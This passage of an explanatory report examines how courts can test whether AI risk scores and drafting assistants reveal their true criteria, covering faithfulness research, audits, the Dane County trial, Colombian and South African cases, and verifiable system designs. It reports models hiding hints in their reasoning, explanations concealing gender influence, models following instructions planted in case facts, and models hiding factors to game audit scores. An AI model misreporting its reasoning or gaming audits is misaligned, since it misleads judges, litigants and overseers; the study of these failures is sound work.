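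The readings are approximate. When the researchers removed the correction for common words, the commitment step moved in 8 of 30 cases. A model may also use its internal representation of an article without naming the article again. A direct test of this would require altering the representation during the reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes. Sadhu and colleagues suggest this test but did not run it.

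*Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes* confirms that a language model's internal states carry information about its legal verdicts. Small models, called probes, learned to read from these states which way the language model leaned in a court case, even when the case was highly ambiguous. But only one type of probe worked, and different measures of which reasoning steps mattered overlapped little. Chen et al. (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, broke models' legal judgments down into interactions between phrases in the input. Even when the text looked correct, a significant portion of these interactions could represent misleading or irrelevant logic. This supports the main finding of the swap experiments, that a sound-looking legal text is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

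### What thirty cases can establish

Thirty cases per condition is a small sample. Qwen3-14B changed 31.0% of its verdicts between Articles 8 and 3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.8% to 48.3%. Only two of the 15 comparisons between pairs of models on that task were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for multiple comparisons. A court could not use these results to choose the most faithful model.

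A small test that finds no failures can be misleading. Suppose an auditor performs 30 swaps on a drafting assistant, each in a different case where the verdict should change, and the verdict changes every time. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. For a failure rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. In a court with 1,000 bail cases a year, there could still be almost 100 failures.

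The upper limit after n trials without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

In the CaseHOLD results, for example, Qwen3-8B kept its answer in all 18 usable cases, and the reported confidence interval for the rate of change is 0% to 0%. That interval is misleadingly narrow. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, and since none of the 18 answers had changed, no new sample could contain a change. By the formula above, the true rate of change could be as high as 15.3%.

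These calculations also assume that the auditor draws cases at random from those the court handles. An auditor who reran Dorn's file thirty times would learn how the assistant treats Dorn, but almost nothing about how it treats other defendants.

The study's results may not carry over to court software for other reasons too. None of the seven models was a deployed court tool, and most were small. The one model built for legal reasoning was an approximate reconstruction, because its developers had not released the exact version it was based on. The researchers also used only one random seed. In a separate experiment, the models often followed an instruction planted in the case facts, a weakness that an authority swap would not reveal. The study gives courts a method and a strong reason to use it, but a court still has to test its own assistant.

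### Testing reasons about the facts

A draft also gives factual grounds, which a tester can change in much the same way. Suppose the assistant wrote that nothing in the file excuses Dorn's missed hearings. His lawyer could add the hospital's letter to the file and run the assistant again. If the assistant still proposes detention in the same words, the lack of an excuse probably was not the reason for its proposal.

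Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on quiz questions. Rastogi gave a model several possible answers, such as films, each with a short profile. The model chose one, and its output named an answer it had rejected and what that answer's profile lacked, such as the date of the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with that fact to the profile and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead.

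With three small open models and four options per question, the missing fact moved the choice to the rival more than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The reasons a model stated therefore seemed to have some effect on its choice. But the result did not clearly replicate with three other models, or with the original models and six options. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected rival's profile than when he added it to an option the model had never mentioned. This was the strongest effect in the study, and it was unrelated to the stated reasons.

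Dorn's lawyer would need that control too. If the hospital's letter changes the proposal, she should check that an irrelevant document of the same length, such as a gas bill, doesn't change it too.

Rastogi also found errors that a lawyer can catch by reading the file, without rerunning the model. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the fact listed as missing was already in the profile. His own software had made a similar mistake, sometimes recording a model's choice as the option the model had just rejected. If he hadn't corrected this, he would have reported six statistically supported effects instead of four. An auditor who automates a test should therefore read a good sample of the answers herself.

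A model's account of which source mattered can be even less accurate. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a set of documents for each of 200 questions and asked which document's removal would change its decision most. They then removed each document in turn and measured the effect. The model picked correctly for only 26% of the questions. If Dorn's judge asks the assistant which precedent was decisive, she should treat the reply as a guess until somebody reruns the case without that precedent.

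The closest legal work is Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula's FACET (2026), which alters the facts of US tort cases (disputes over wrongful harm) and checks whether the model's account of which factors mattered changes to match. According to Sadhu and colleagues, the account changed to match for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. This may be because a model recites textbook factors whatever the facts are. If so, the most conventional grounds in a draft judgment may need the most testing.

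### From hidden hints to prediction

Judges may find a chain of thought more convincing than a bare citation, because it looks like a record of the model's thinking. Researchers first tested chains of thought mainly by adding a hint to a question, such as a note favouring one answer, and seeing whether the model switched to that answer. If it did, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that models often used the hints without disclosing them.

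That result is now largely of historical interest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) explains that hint tests work only on models that fall for hints, and newer models do so less often. When a model ignores a hint, the tester can't tell whether its reasoning would have disclosed it. The number of undisclosed hints could therefore fall because models have become harder to mislead, even if their explanations haven't improved.

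In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A supplier that builds a court tool on a model like this would need its own evidence before claiming that the tool's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer.

Mayne and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI developer Google DeepMind, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers in similar cases, as they should if they reveal the model's criteria. The researchers gave a model a short description, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second language model then predicted, once without the explanation and once with it, how the first would answer for a patient who differed in one or two features.

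Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An explanation that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and one that lowered the observer's accuracy would score below zero.

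Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The average gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models. They reached the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. An observer also predicted a model slightly better from its own explanation than from one that another company's model had written for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So the explanations seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider could not work out from its answers.

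This is good evidence against dismissing such explanations altogether. The assistant's account of Dorn's case will probably help his lawyer guess how the assistant would treat a similar defendant, and so decide which tests to run first.

This evidence is much weaker support for trusting any particular explanation. For the models whose rates the researchers list, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing four women to die by acting. It did nothing, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it acted. A judge who read only the original explanation would have thought that gender played no part.

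The average gain was also lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%. None of the tasks was a legal decision, and a bail decision probably has more in common with a moral dilemma than with a diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not offer enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that models' explanations of themselves probably do not come from introspection, and that tests of faithfulness often treat a single run as definitive although both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs. The second objection applies in part to Mayne and colleagues, who collected one answer per case. However, they reran two of the models many times and concluded that this variation did not account for most of the shortfall. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation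 can make a model's answers less accurate. An auditor should therefore keep the request for reasons in the prompt when testing the assistant, because the assistant may behave differently without it.

### Choosing which grounds to check

Each ground takes several runs to test, so an auditor usually cannot test them all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that testing only the grounds the draft presents as most important rewards a system for leaving grounds out.

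In this scheme, a model gives each factor a number from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. The auditor changes a factor a few times, records how often the answer changes, and deducts the squared difference between that share and the model's number from the model's score. If a factor changes the answer half the time, the truthful report is 0.5. But three runs can only produce a share of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so the truthful report always loses points, 0.083 on average. The auditor never tests a factor reported as 0, so there is no deduction for it, and a model can get the best score by reporting 0 for every factor.

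Rewarding the model for each reported factor that the auditor checks does not solve the problem, because the model can then increase its reward by reporting factors that had no influence. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving every factor some chance of being checked, whatever the model reports, and using the rest of the audit budget on the factors it reports as important. In experiments with five commercial models, the models switched almost completely between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed.

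Those models were given explicit payoffs, whereas nobody scores the assistant while it drafts the decision in Dorn's case. But a supplier could tune its product to the grounds it expects auditors to test. The auditor should therefore replace article 12 and change the missed hearings, since the draft relies on both, and use some runs to change facts that the draft never mentions, such as Dorn's address.

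## Checking the judge's account of how the AI was used

Even if an independent expert had tested both tools in Dorn's case and published an accurate account of each, his lawyer still wouldn't know whether either tool affected the judge, who might have refused bail based on the file alone. The lawyer's only evidence of the tools' influence is the judge's own statement that the score supported her conclusion.

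### Three assurances

A judge can answer such doubts by saying that the score did not determine her decision, that she had already decided, or that she only used the software for drafting. Each answer is a claim about what she would have decided without the AI, a situation that never happened.

"The score was not determinative" means that Dorn's judge would have refused bail even if she had never seen the score of 8. Under *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin judges may not treat a score as determinative, but a judge can write that sentence whether or not it is true. The sentence can also be read as the weaker claim that her other reasons were enough to justify detention. That may be true even if the score changed her mind, because article 12 permits detention but doesn't require it.

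A judge who says "I had already decided" is also claiming to have decided before seeing the screen. But a judge can still change a decision until signing it. If the screen had shown a 3, a judge who leaned towards detention might have reread the hospital's letter.

When a judge says "I only used it for drafting," the AI may still have affected the decision, since deciding and writing often aren't separate. Judges sometimes abandon a result because they can't write a convincing justification for it, and an assistant that supplies fluent paragraphs removes that test.

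Even if a judgment is only a public justification, a judge who offers one of these assurances is making a factual claim about herself. Nobody can see how she would have decided the same case without the AI's output, but a court can show the output in some cases, chosen at random, and withhold it in others. The two groups of cases will be alike on average, so if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the output caused the difference.

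### The Dane County trial

Researchers ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first real-world randomised trial, to their knowledge, of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which gives each defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, and flags a risk of new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return.

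Clerks calculated the PSA in every case. They gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. A court employee assigned the case numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't see which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't choose which group a case went into.

The first analysis covers 1,891 people whose cases began in the first 12 months.

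| Judge's decision | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bail over $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. These totals seem to support the statement that "the score was not determinative", but changes in individual decisions can cancel out in the totals. If a tool moves ten people from release to cash bail and ten others from cash bail to release, the totals stay the same although twenty people have received a different decision.

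*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% where the judge had. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true increase probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. The paper's counts also show that where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of cases without the printout and 51.6% with it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 14.9% of cases without the printout and 11.4% with it.

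These figures even allow a rough statement about individuals. Take the defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail and who received it from a judge who had seen the printout. The share of them who owed that result to the printout is at least

(51.6 − 43.3) / 51.6 = 16%.

If the printout never pushed the judge away from its own recommendation, the estimated share of decisions it changed is 16%. If it sometimes did, the share is higher, because decisions about other defendants must have moved the opposite way to produce the same totals. So in that courtroom "the score was not determinative" may have been true of most of these decisions, but it was probably false of about one in six or more, and we can't tell from the trial which ones.

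A judge can follow a tool more often without deciding any better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's ability to tell who would miss court or commit a crime. Replacing the judge with the PSA or a language model made the classifications worse.

The first analysis also gave suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated as risky. If that effect is real, it would be very hard to find by other means. An accurate account of the tool would not mention gender, because the PSA doesn't use it, and neither would a judge who was unaware of the effect.

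### How far the trial reaches

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original analysis looked at only one judge. The paper used the Dane County data to simulate several judges, replacing some of the original judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, and examined how this changed the estimated effect. A court therefore can't apply the 5.6 points from Dane County to Dorn's judge, who may be more independent or much less so.

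The printout also summarised the defendant's criminal history, so the trial can't separate the influence of the score from the influence of a convenient summary. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may also learn what it tends to recommend and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the measured effect too small.

Later work has mostly used such trials to improve the tools. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the Dane County data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah to compare decisions by judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. Its researchers had all the information the judges had at the time. In Dane County they had lacked some of it, such as what the lawyers told the judge about a defendant's family and job.

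Both trials tested a short score and a recommendation. A draft judgment might influence a judge more, because it supplies reasons along with the result, or less, if she opens it only after making up her mind. Withholding the draft at random would measure its whole effect. A more direct test would use closed or invented cases and choose at random whether the draft argues for detention or release. If judges use drafts only for the wording, those given drafts for detention should detain as often as those given drafts for release.

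### Colombia: before or after ChatGPT

Most disputes about a judge's account concern a single case, where a trial is no help. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), from Colombia's Constitutional Court, shows what a reviewing court can do instead. The case concerned a young boy with autism whose health insurer refused to exempt him from fees for his therapy. A municipal judge ordered the insurer to waive the fees and cover his transport. The insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the order.

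In his written reasons, the circuit judge reproduced four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, with the answers. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant such claims, whether charging the fees is a barrier to care, and whether the constitutional court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answers largely favoured the boy.

The constitutional court had to establish whether the judge or ChatGPT had decided the case, and it relied on two kinds of evidence. One was the judge's sworn statement that he had reached the decision by traditional legal reasoning. He said he had consulted ChatGPT only as a working tool, much as he might search a library catalogue for a document.

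The other was the order of his written reasons, which have eleven numbered parts. The eighth states the position he will take, the ninth lists the constitutional provisions, and the tenth describes a 2016 precedent with very similar facts. In the eleventh he concludes that the fees were a barrier to care, and only then says that he will use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". The court concluded that he had decided first and used ChatGPT afterwards. It therefore found no violation of due process and treated his decision as fully valid.

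This is weak evidence of timing, because both parts of it come from the man whose account the court was checking. He chose the order of the text and could have written part eight last. In explaining its finding, the court mentions no dated draft and no record of the chat. Another part of his account was unreliable. He wrote that he had checked ChatGPT's information, but the judgment repeats ChatGPT's wrong claim that Law 1753 of 2015 governs the exemption. The court itself remarked that his questions were directed at how the case might be resolved, and such questions fit poorly with a decision he had already made.

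There is much better evidence that the judge would have reached the same result without ChatGPT. A lower court had already ruled for the boy, and the constitutional court had ruled the same way on similar facts in 2016. But this evidence would not have been enough to answer the court's question, because the right at stake was to have a competent judge decide the case, and a machine can also reach the correct result.

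The Corte Constitucional also put questions to ChatGPT, in March 2024. The answers varied depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge, a student or neither. The test could not establish when the circuit judge had asked his questions, but it helped persuade the court that printing the questions and answers was only a partial disclosure. Judges who use AI must now tell the parties, explain the tool's abilities and limits, say why they needed it, and disclose what data they used and what place the information has in the decision. The court added that judges should not ask a tool how to resolve a case if the tool is not specialised and authorised for Colombian legal work. It would be far easier for an examiner with the saved prompts to check whether a judge followed that rule than to establish when he made up his mind.

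### South Africa: a case that doesn't exist

The Colombian judge volunteered that he had used ChatGPT, but nobody had disclosed any use of AI in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one, and an acting judge (a lawyer who sits temporarily) refused. The same judge later ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father sought a further appeal. On 31 July 2026, three judges dismissed the father's challenge to this later order.

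Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers submitted a list of errors in the acting judge's later judgment. Some real cases had the wrong citation, and some quotations came from other cases. The judgment also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers accepted the list. The judgment attributed some of the false references to the mother's junior counsel, but both sides agreed that she had not supplied any of them.

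Judge Wright, with whom Judge Mahosi agreed, found the order correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case, but wrote, "I make no finding on whether AI was used". She had not asked the acting judge. In her view, a discussion in chambers without the litigants would have been improper, and he should give his explanation to the body that regulates his conduct.

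She wrote that a "judgment must reflect the Judge's considered view", not the output of a process that hides how the conclusion was reached. If she had been able to conclude that AI generated the reasoning and that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have found a breach of section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair hearing before a court. She couldn't conclude that, so she chose a remedy that didn't require it. The father was entitled to a decision based on law that exists, so she reconsidered the order and came to the same result. She also said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for an investigation.

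She was right to be cautious, because the invented case is strong evidence that the acting judge didn't check his authorities but little evidence of whether he or the software made the decision. He may have made up his mind on the facts and then asked the software for supporting cases, or he may have let it do everything. A judge who lets AI decide but looks up each citation would leave no invented case in the ruling.

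In a judgment of 2 July 2026, which Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court declared that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all, whether or not they affected the outcome. Anyone with a legal database can apply this rule. But it can overturn a correct result because of errors that didn't affect it, and it doesn't cover a machine-made judgment with accurate citations. Opperman's approach is less wasteful where the appeal court has the full file and can decide the case itself.

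### Provisional views, drafts and disclosure

*The right to a human judge*, an analysis of the South African case by the law firm Webber Wentzel, explains why stronger proof could not be obtained. South African courts presume that judges honour their oath unless cogent evidence shows otherwise, and such evidence would most likely come from the drafting process, which is confidential. Better records would at least mean that the evidence exists.

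One option is for Dorn's judge to record a provisional view after the hearing, before she opens the score or the draft. She writes down the result she favours and her main reasons, and the court's system stores the note with the time. If she wrote "detain, two missed hearings", the dated note supports her claim that she had already decided. If she wrote "release" and then detained him, his lawyer has good reason to ask what changed. The change wouldn't prove that she gave in to the score, which might have led her to recheck something important in the file. A matching note isn't conclusive either, since she might have changed her mind overnight if she hadn't seen the score of 8.

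Notes of a judge's provisional views are more informative across many cases. Suppose she departs from her provisional view in 60 of 500 cases, and 50 of those changes are towards the tool's recommendation. She would find it hard to claim that the scores never affect her decisions. Some judges would change their minds on a second look anyway, so the court should withhold the score in a random sample of cases and compare the changes there with those in cases where the judge sees it.

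Provisional notes take a few minutes per case, and a judge may cling to her first view because she has written it down. Researchers need to test whether the notes make judges more independent or just more stubborn. The notes also don't work for a search tool, because a judge uses it to form a view.

Drafts and edits are more useful for checking the claim "I only used it for drafting". A lawyer writing for the news site ITWeb recalls a similar dispute about a human assistant. In 1999, as a trainee, the lawyer wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award after the arbitrator had explained his views. The arbitrator then edited the draft substantially. The losing company learned of this from his detailed fee records and argued that he had delegated the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the challenge because the parties had agreed to such help. It said the ultimate question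 was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

For a language model, the best evidence on that question is usually the instruction that came before the draft. If Dorn's judge typed "draft reasons for detention under article 12", she had chosen the result herself, whereas if she typed "draft a decision on this file", the assistant proposed it. Edits are harder to interpret, since a judge may leave a draft almost untouched because she agrees with every word, or rewrite each sentence without reconsidering the outcome. Timestamps can help in extreme cases, such as when a judge signs a twenty-page draft three minutes after it appears. All this evidence depends on the court having kept the logs.

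Disclosure is the easiest check, but official positions on it differ. Under October 2025 guidance for England and Wales, judges generally need not describe their preparatory work, including work with AI. New Zealand's guidance says judges need not disclose the use of a chatbot. By contrast, Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 give parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted. According to media reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI, including the tool and what it contributed. Webber Wentzel knows of no binding instrument anywhere that requires disclosure, although the Colombian ruling comes close.

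The firm expects that a duty to disclose would make hidden reliance easier to prove, because a reviewing body could test the judge's statement instead of reconstructing what happened in her chambers. That depends on what she has to disclose, since "I used AI for drafting" gives a reviewer almost nothing to test. The Colombian judge's disclosure was useful because he printed the exact questions and answers, so others could spot the wrong statute and try the tool themselves. His openness also drew criticism from Colombia's constitutional court. If he had pasted in the same answers without attribution, perhaps nobody would have noticed. Courts that want honest disclosure should therefore treat concealment more severely than an admitted mistake.

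### Secrecy and independence

Judges have good reasons to keep their deliberations secret. They need to be able to try out a view and drop it. If the parties could read a judge's provisional notes, the losing side would quote the discarded views on appeal, and judges would start writing their notes for the appeal court instead of for themselves. On a panel, the notes would also reveal who had disagreed.

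Records of how much judges rely on the tool could also threaten their independence. A ministry that knew how often each judge departed from the risk score could put pressure on those who departed from it most. Judges who worried about this might then follow the score more closely, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the records.

These are stronger arguments against open access than against keeping records at all. The judiciary, not the ministry, could hold the records under seal and publish figures only for a court as a whole. An independent examiner could open an individual file when there is a specific warning sign, such as a citation to an invented authority or a decision signed implausibly quickly. The threshold has to be lower than proof that a machine decided the case, because a litigant would otherwise need the sealed evidence to get access to it. Such a formal procedure would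 also meet Opperman's objection to private conversations, provided the parties know about it and can respond to the result.

The examiner could report the sequence of events without disclosing the notes. In Dorn's case, she would need to say only that the judge recorded "release" at 10.14, opened the risk score at 10.20 and signed a detention order at 10.31. His lawyer could then ask the appeal court to consider the judge's reliance on the score, and to decide on bail afresh without it.

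## Building court systems whose criteria can be checked

Dorn's lawyer needed reruns, an expert and saved records to find out about one postcode. Much of that work was necessary because of what the court and its supplier chose to build or buy long before Dorn's arrest. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that designers have far more powerful tools for making a system accountable than anyone who tries to do so later. A court can choose among four designs, or combine them.

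| Design | What an outsider can verify | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The whole calculation, on paper | Skilled development work, and possibly some accuracy | Free text; factors that stand in for poverty or ethnicity |
| Explicit rules or arguments | Every step from the facts to the result | Lawyers who write and maintain the rules | Errors in the facts that go in |
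| Cryptographic proof | That a fixed but secret program produced this output from this input | Heavy computation and specialist staff | A bad program, or a bad method of explaining it |
| Independent testing | How often each stated criterion fails a test | New tests for as long as the court uses the system | An average rate can't settle one defendant's case |

### Scores that a lawyer can add up

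Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If an explanation agreed with an opaque model in every case, she argued, it could replace the model. An explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a litigant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

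Suppose Dorn's court replaces its risk tool with a points score. A defendant gets one point for each missed hearing, up to three, one for having a pending charge and one for being under 25. The developers chose the points so that the following formula fits the court's past cases:

risk of missing court = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − points))

The court prints the results, so nobody has to use the formula.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
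|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Dorn is 23, has missed two hearings and has a pending charge, so he gets 4 points and a risk of 50%. If his lawyer persuades the court to ignore the hearing he missed while in hospital, he drops to 3 points and 27%. She can see that his address adds no points and, if the "high risk" label starts at 4, that losing any one point would remove the label.

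She still has to check some other defendants' scores against the printed table. A readable score can also be unfair. For example, missed hearings may partly reflect poor bus services. But she at least knows which factor to challenge.

The main objection is that a simple model may predict less accurately. For predicting reoffending, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) found that a formula using only age and previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. A more flexible method with seven factors did no better, probably because court records leave out most of what determines whether someone reoffends, so a complex model finds few extra patterns. Outside criminal justice, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared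 interpretable and standard methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

However, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025) that TabPFN, an opaque neural network, outperformed earlier methods on average across tables of up to 10,000 rows. That average doesn't show that TabPFN would predict missed hearings any better, but it does mean that a 2018 comparison can't settle the question for a court buying software in 2026. Rudin's claim was also mainly about structured data with meaningful fields, not tasks like drafting a judgment, which no existing points table can do.

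A court can compare opaque and interpretable models on its own cases by asking bidders to build both. Rudin similarly proposed that anyone introducing an opaque model should report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. If the opaque model is one percentage point more accurate, a court with 10,000 bail cases a year would get 100 fewer wrong predictions from it. By Metikoš and van Domselaar's reasoning, the interpretable model would still be the better choice if lawyers who could read it got over 100 more wrong predictions corrected in time than they would with the opaque model.

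### Rules and arguments that are the calculation

A rule-based system reaches its result by following its stated rules, so the explanation matches the calculation unless someone misreports it. Rules that a method such as LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations) infers from an opaque model's behaviour may not match the model's calculation, because they only approximate it.

Ordinary rules handle exceptions and competing claims poorly. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) therefore favours computational argumentation, in which a program stores the parties' arguments and records which arguments attack which others. In the basic version, the program accepts an argument only if it rejects every argument that attacks it. More complex versions give each argument its own conditions for acceptance.

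One of their examples concerns Adam, who injured Bob and pleads self-defence. The evidence establishes that Bob threatened Adam with a weapon, that Bob then tried to walk away, and that Bob's injuries are much worse than Adam's. The program applies four conditions:

- Adam was in immediate danger if Bob threatened him and did not try to walk away.
- Adam used excessive force if Bob tried to walk away or has much worse injuries.
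- Self-defence succeeds if Adam was in danger and either did not use excessive force or is not liable.
- Adam is liable if he used excessive force, was not in danger and has no successful plea of self-defence.

Because Bob tried to walk away, Adam was not in danger and his force was excessive. His plea fails and he is liable.

A reader can also test the conditions on other facts. Suppose Bob never tried to walk away. Adam was then in danger, so he can't be liable under the fourth condition, and because he isn't liable, his plea succeeds under the third. But his force was still excessive, since Bob's injuries are much worse than his. Under Italian law, as Prajescu and Confalonieri summarise it, self-defence does not justify force that exceeds the attack. The conditions therefore contain a mistake. Explicit rules can be wrong, but a defence lawyer or prosecutor could find this mistake by hand,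 and it could be corrected before the next case.

Argumentation can also expose a court's priorities. In another example, a bank customer demands a refund for a payment he did not authorise. He wins because the program ranks customer protection above fairness to the bank. The bank can see that ranking and argue for a different one.

The approach is expensive because lawyers have to turn statutes into exact conditions, although statutes often use general words and sometimes contradict themselves. Prajescu and Confalonieri consider argumentation the most robust form of explanation for courts, since a party can respond with a counterargument. They support this only with examples worked out by hand and leave testing in real courts to future research. They also go too far in claiming that nobody can challenge a rule-based explanation, since Dorn's lawyer can challenge his points total by disputing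 a missed hearing.

The largest gap comes before the rules apply, when somebody has to decide whether the witness statements, medical reports and perhaps a video in a court file show that Bob "tried to walk away". If a language model decides this, an undeclared factor can influence its answer, and the program will then apply the rules correctly to that answer. For example, the model might give a witness's statement more weight because of his address. It might also miss an argument altogether, and the program would then be unable to weigh it.

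Small error rates add up too. If a model reads each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten facts right in only about 60% of ten-fact cases. In Wang and colleagues' contract experiment, translations into formal logic contained many errors, which suggests that courts shouldn't assume a high success rate.

The rules make this gap easier to check. The system can show each fact beside the passage it came from, and both parties can confirm or dispute it before the rules run. An auditor can change a witness's address and see whether the model still finds that Bob tried to walk away. Comparing that yes-or-no answer with a document is much easier than judging a whole draft.

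### Proving which program ran

Some suppliers will refuse to publish their formula. Kroll and colleagues describe how an outsider could still verify that a system applied the same rules, fixed in advance, to everyone, a property they call procedural regularity.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. For Dorn's tool, the supplier would combine the program with a secret random key, calculate a short code from them, and publish the code before the first case. Nobody can work out the program from the code, and the supplier can't later produce a different program that matches it. On the day of the hearing, the court's system would publish similar codes for Dorn's entries and his score. Without a random key, anyone could calculate the codes for all ten possible scores and see which one matched Dorn's.

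These codes alone don't show that the program produced the score. To show that, the supplier adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, two millionaires want the richer one to pay for lunch, and such a proof can establish who should pay without either disclosing her wealth.

In a typical system, software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, and the supplier proves that it holds secret numbers that satisfy them all. The proof must pass checks that depend on random values the supplier can't choose, so a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing. Dorn's lawyer could then verify that the committed program, applied to the committed entries, gave the committed score. On appeal, the court could order the supplier to reveal the program and the keys, then compare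 the program with the published code.

This would stop a supplier from using a special version for one defendant or quietly replacing the program after a complaint. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes similar methods for court-supervised surveillance, in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to actions they have to keep secret. But a supplier could still prove that it applied a terrible rule consistently, or that the program correctly processed a false record of Dorn missing a hearing.

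Kroll and colleagues point out that a proof can also cover a property of the program, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. This is the most promising use of proofs for checking stated criteria. A supplier that claims to ignore addresses could prove that Dorn's score would be the same with any address on the court's list, without revealing the formula. Dorn's supplier could not produce that proof, because his score drops to 5 when his address is changed to one across the river.

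Random choices need similar protection, because a clerk could otherwise rerun a drafting assistant until it proposed detention. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all random choices from one recorded starting number, called a seed, that no interested party controls. The court could then reproduce the draft, provided its hardware and software perform the arithmetic identically each time.

### A proof about an explanation

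*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to LIME, which explains an output by testing slightly altered copies of the input. The paper responds to Bordt and colleagues' objection that a supplier can choose whichever explanation suits it.

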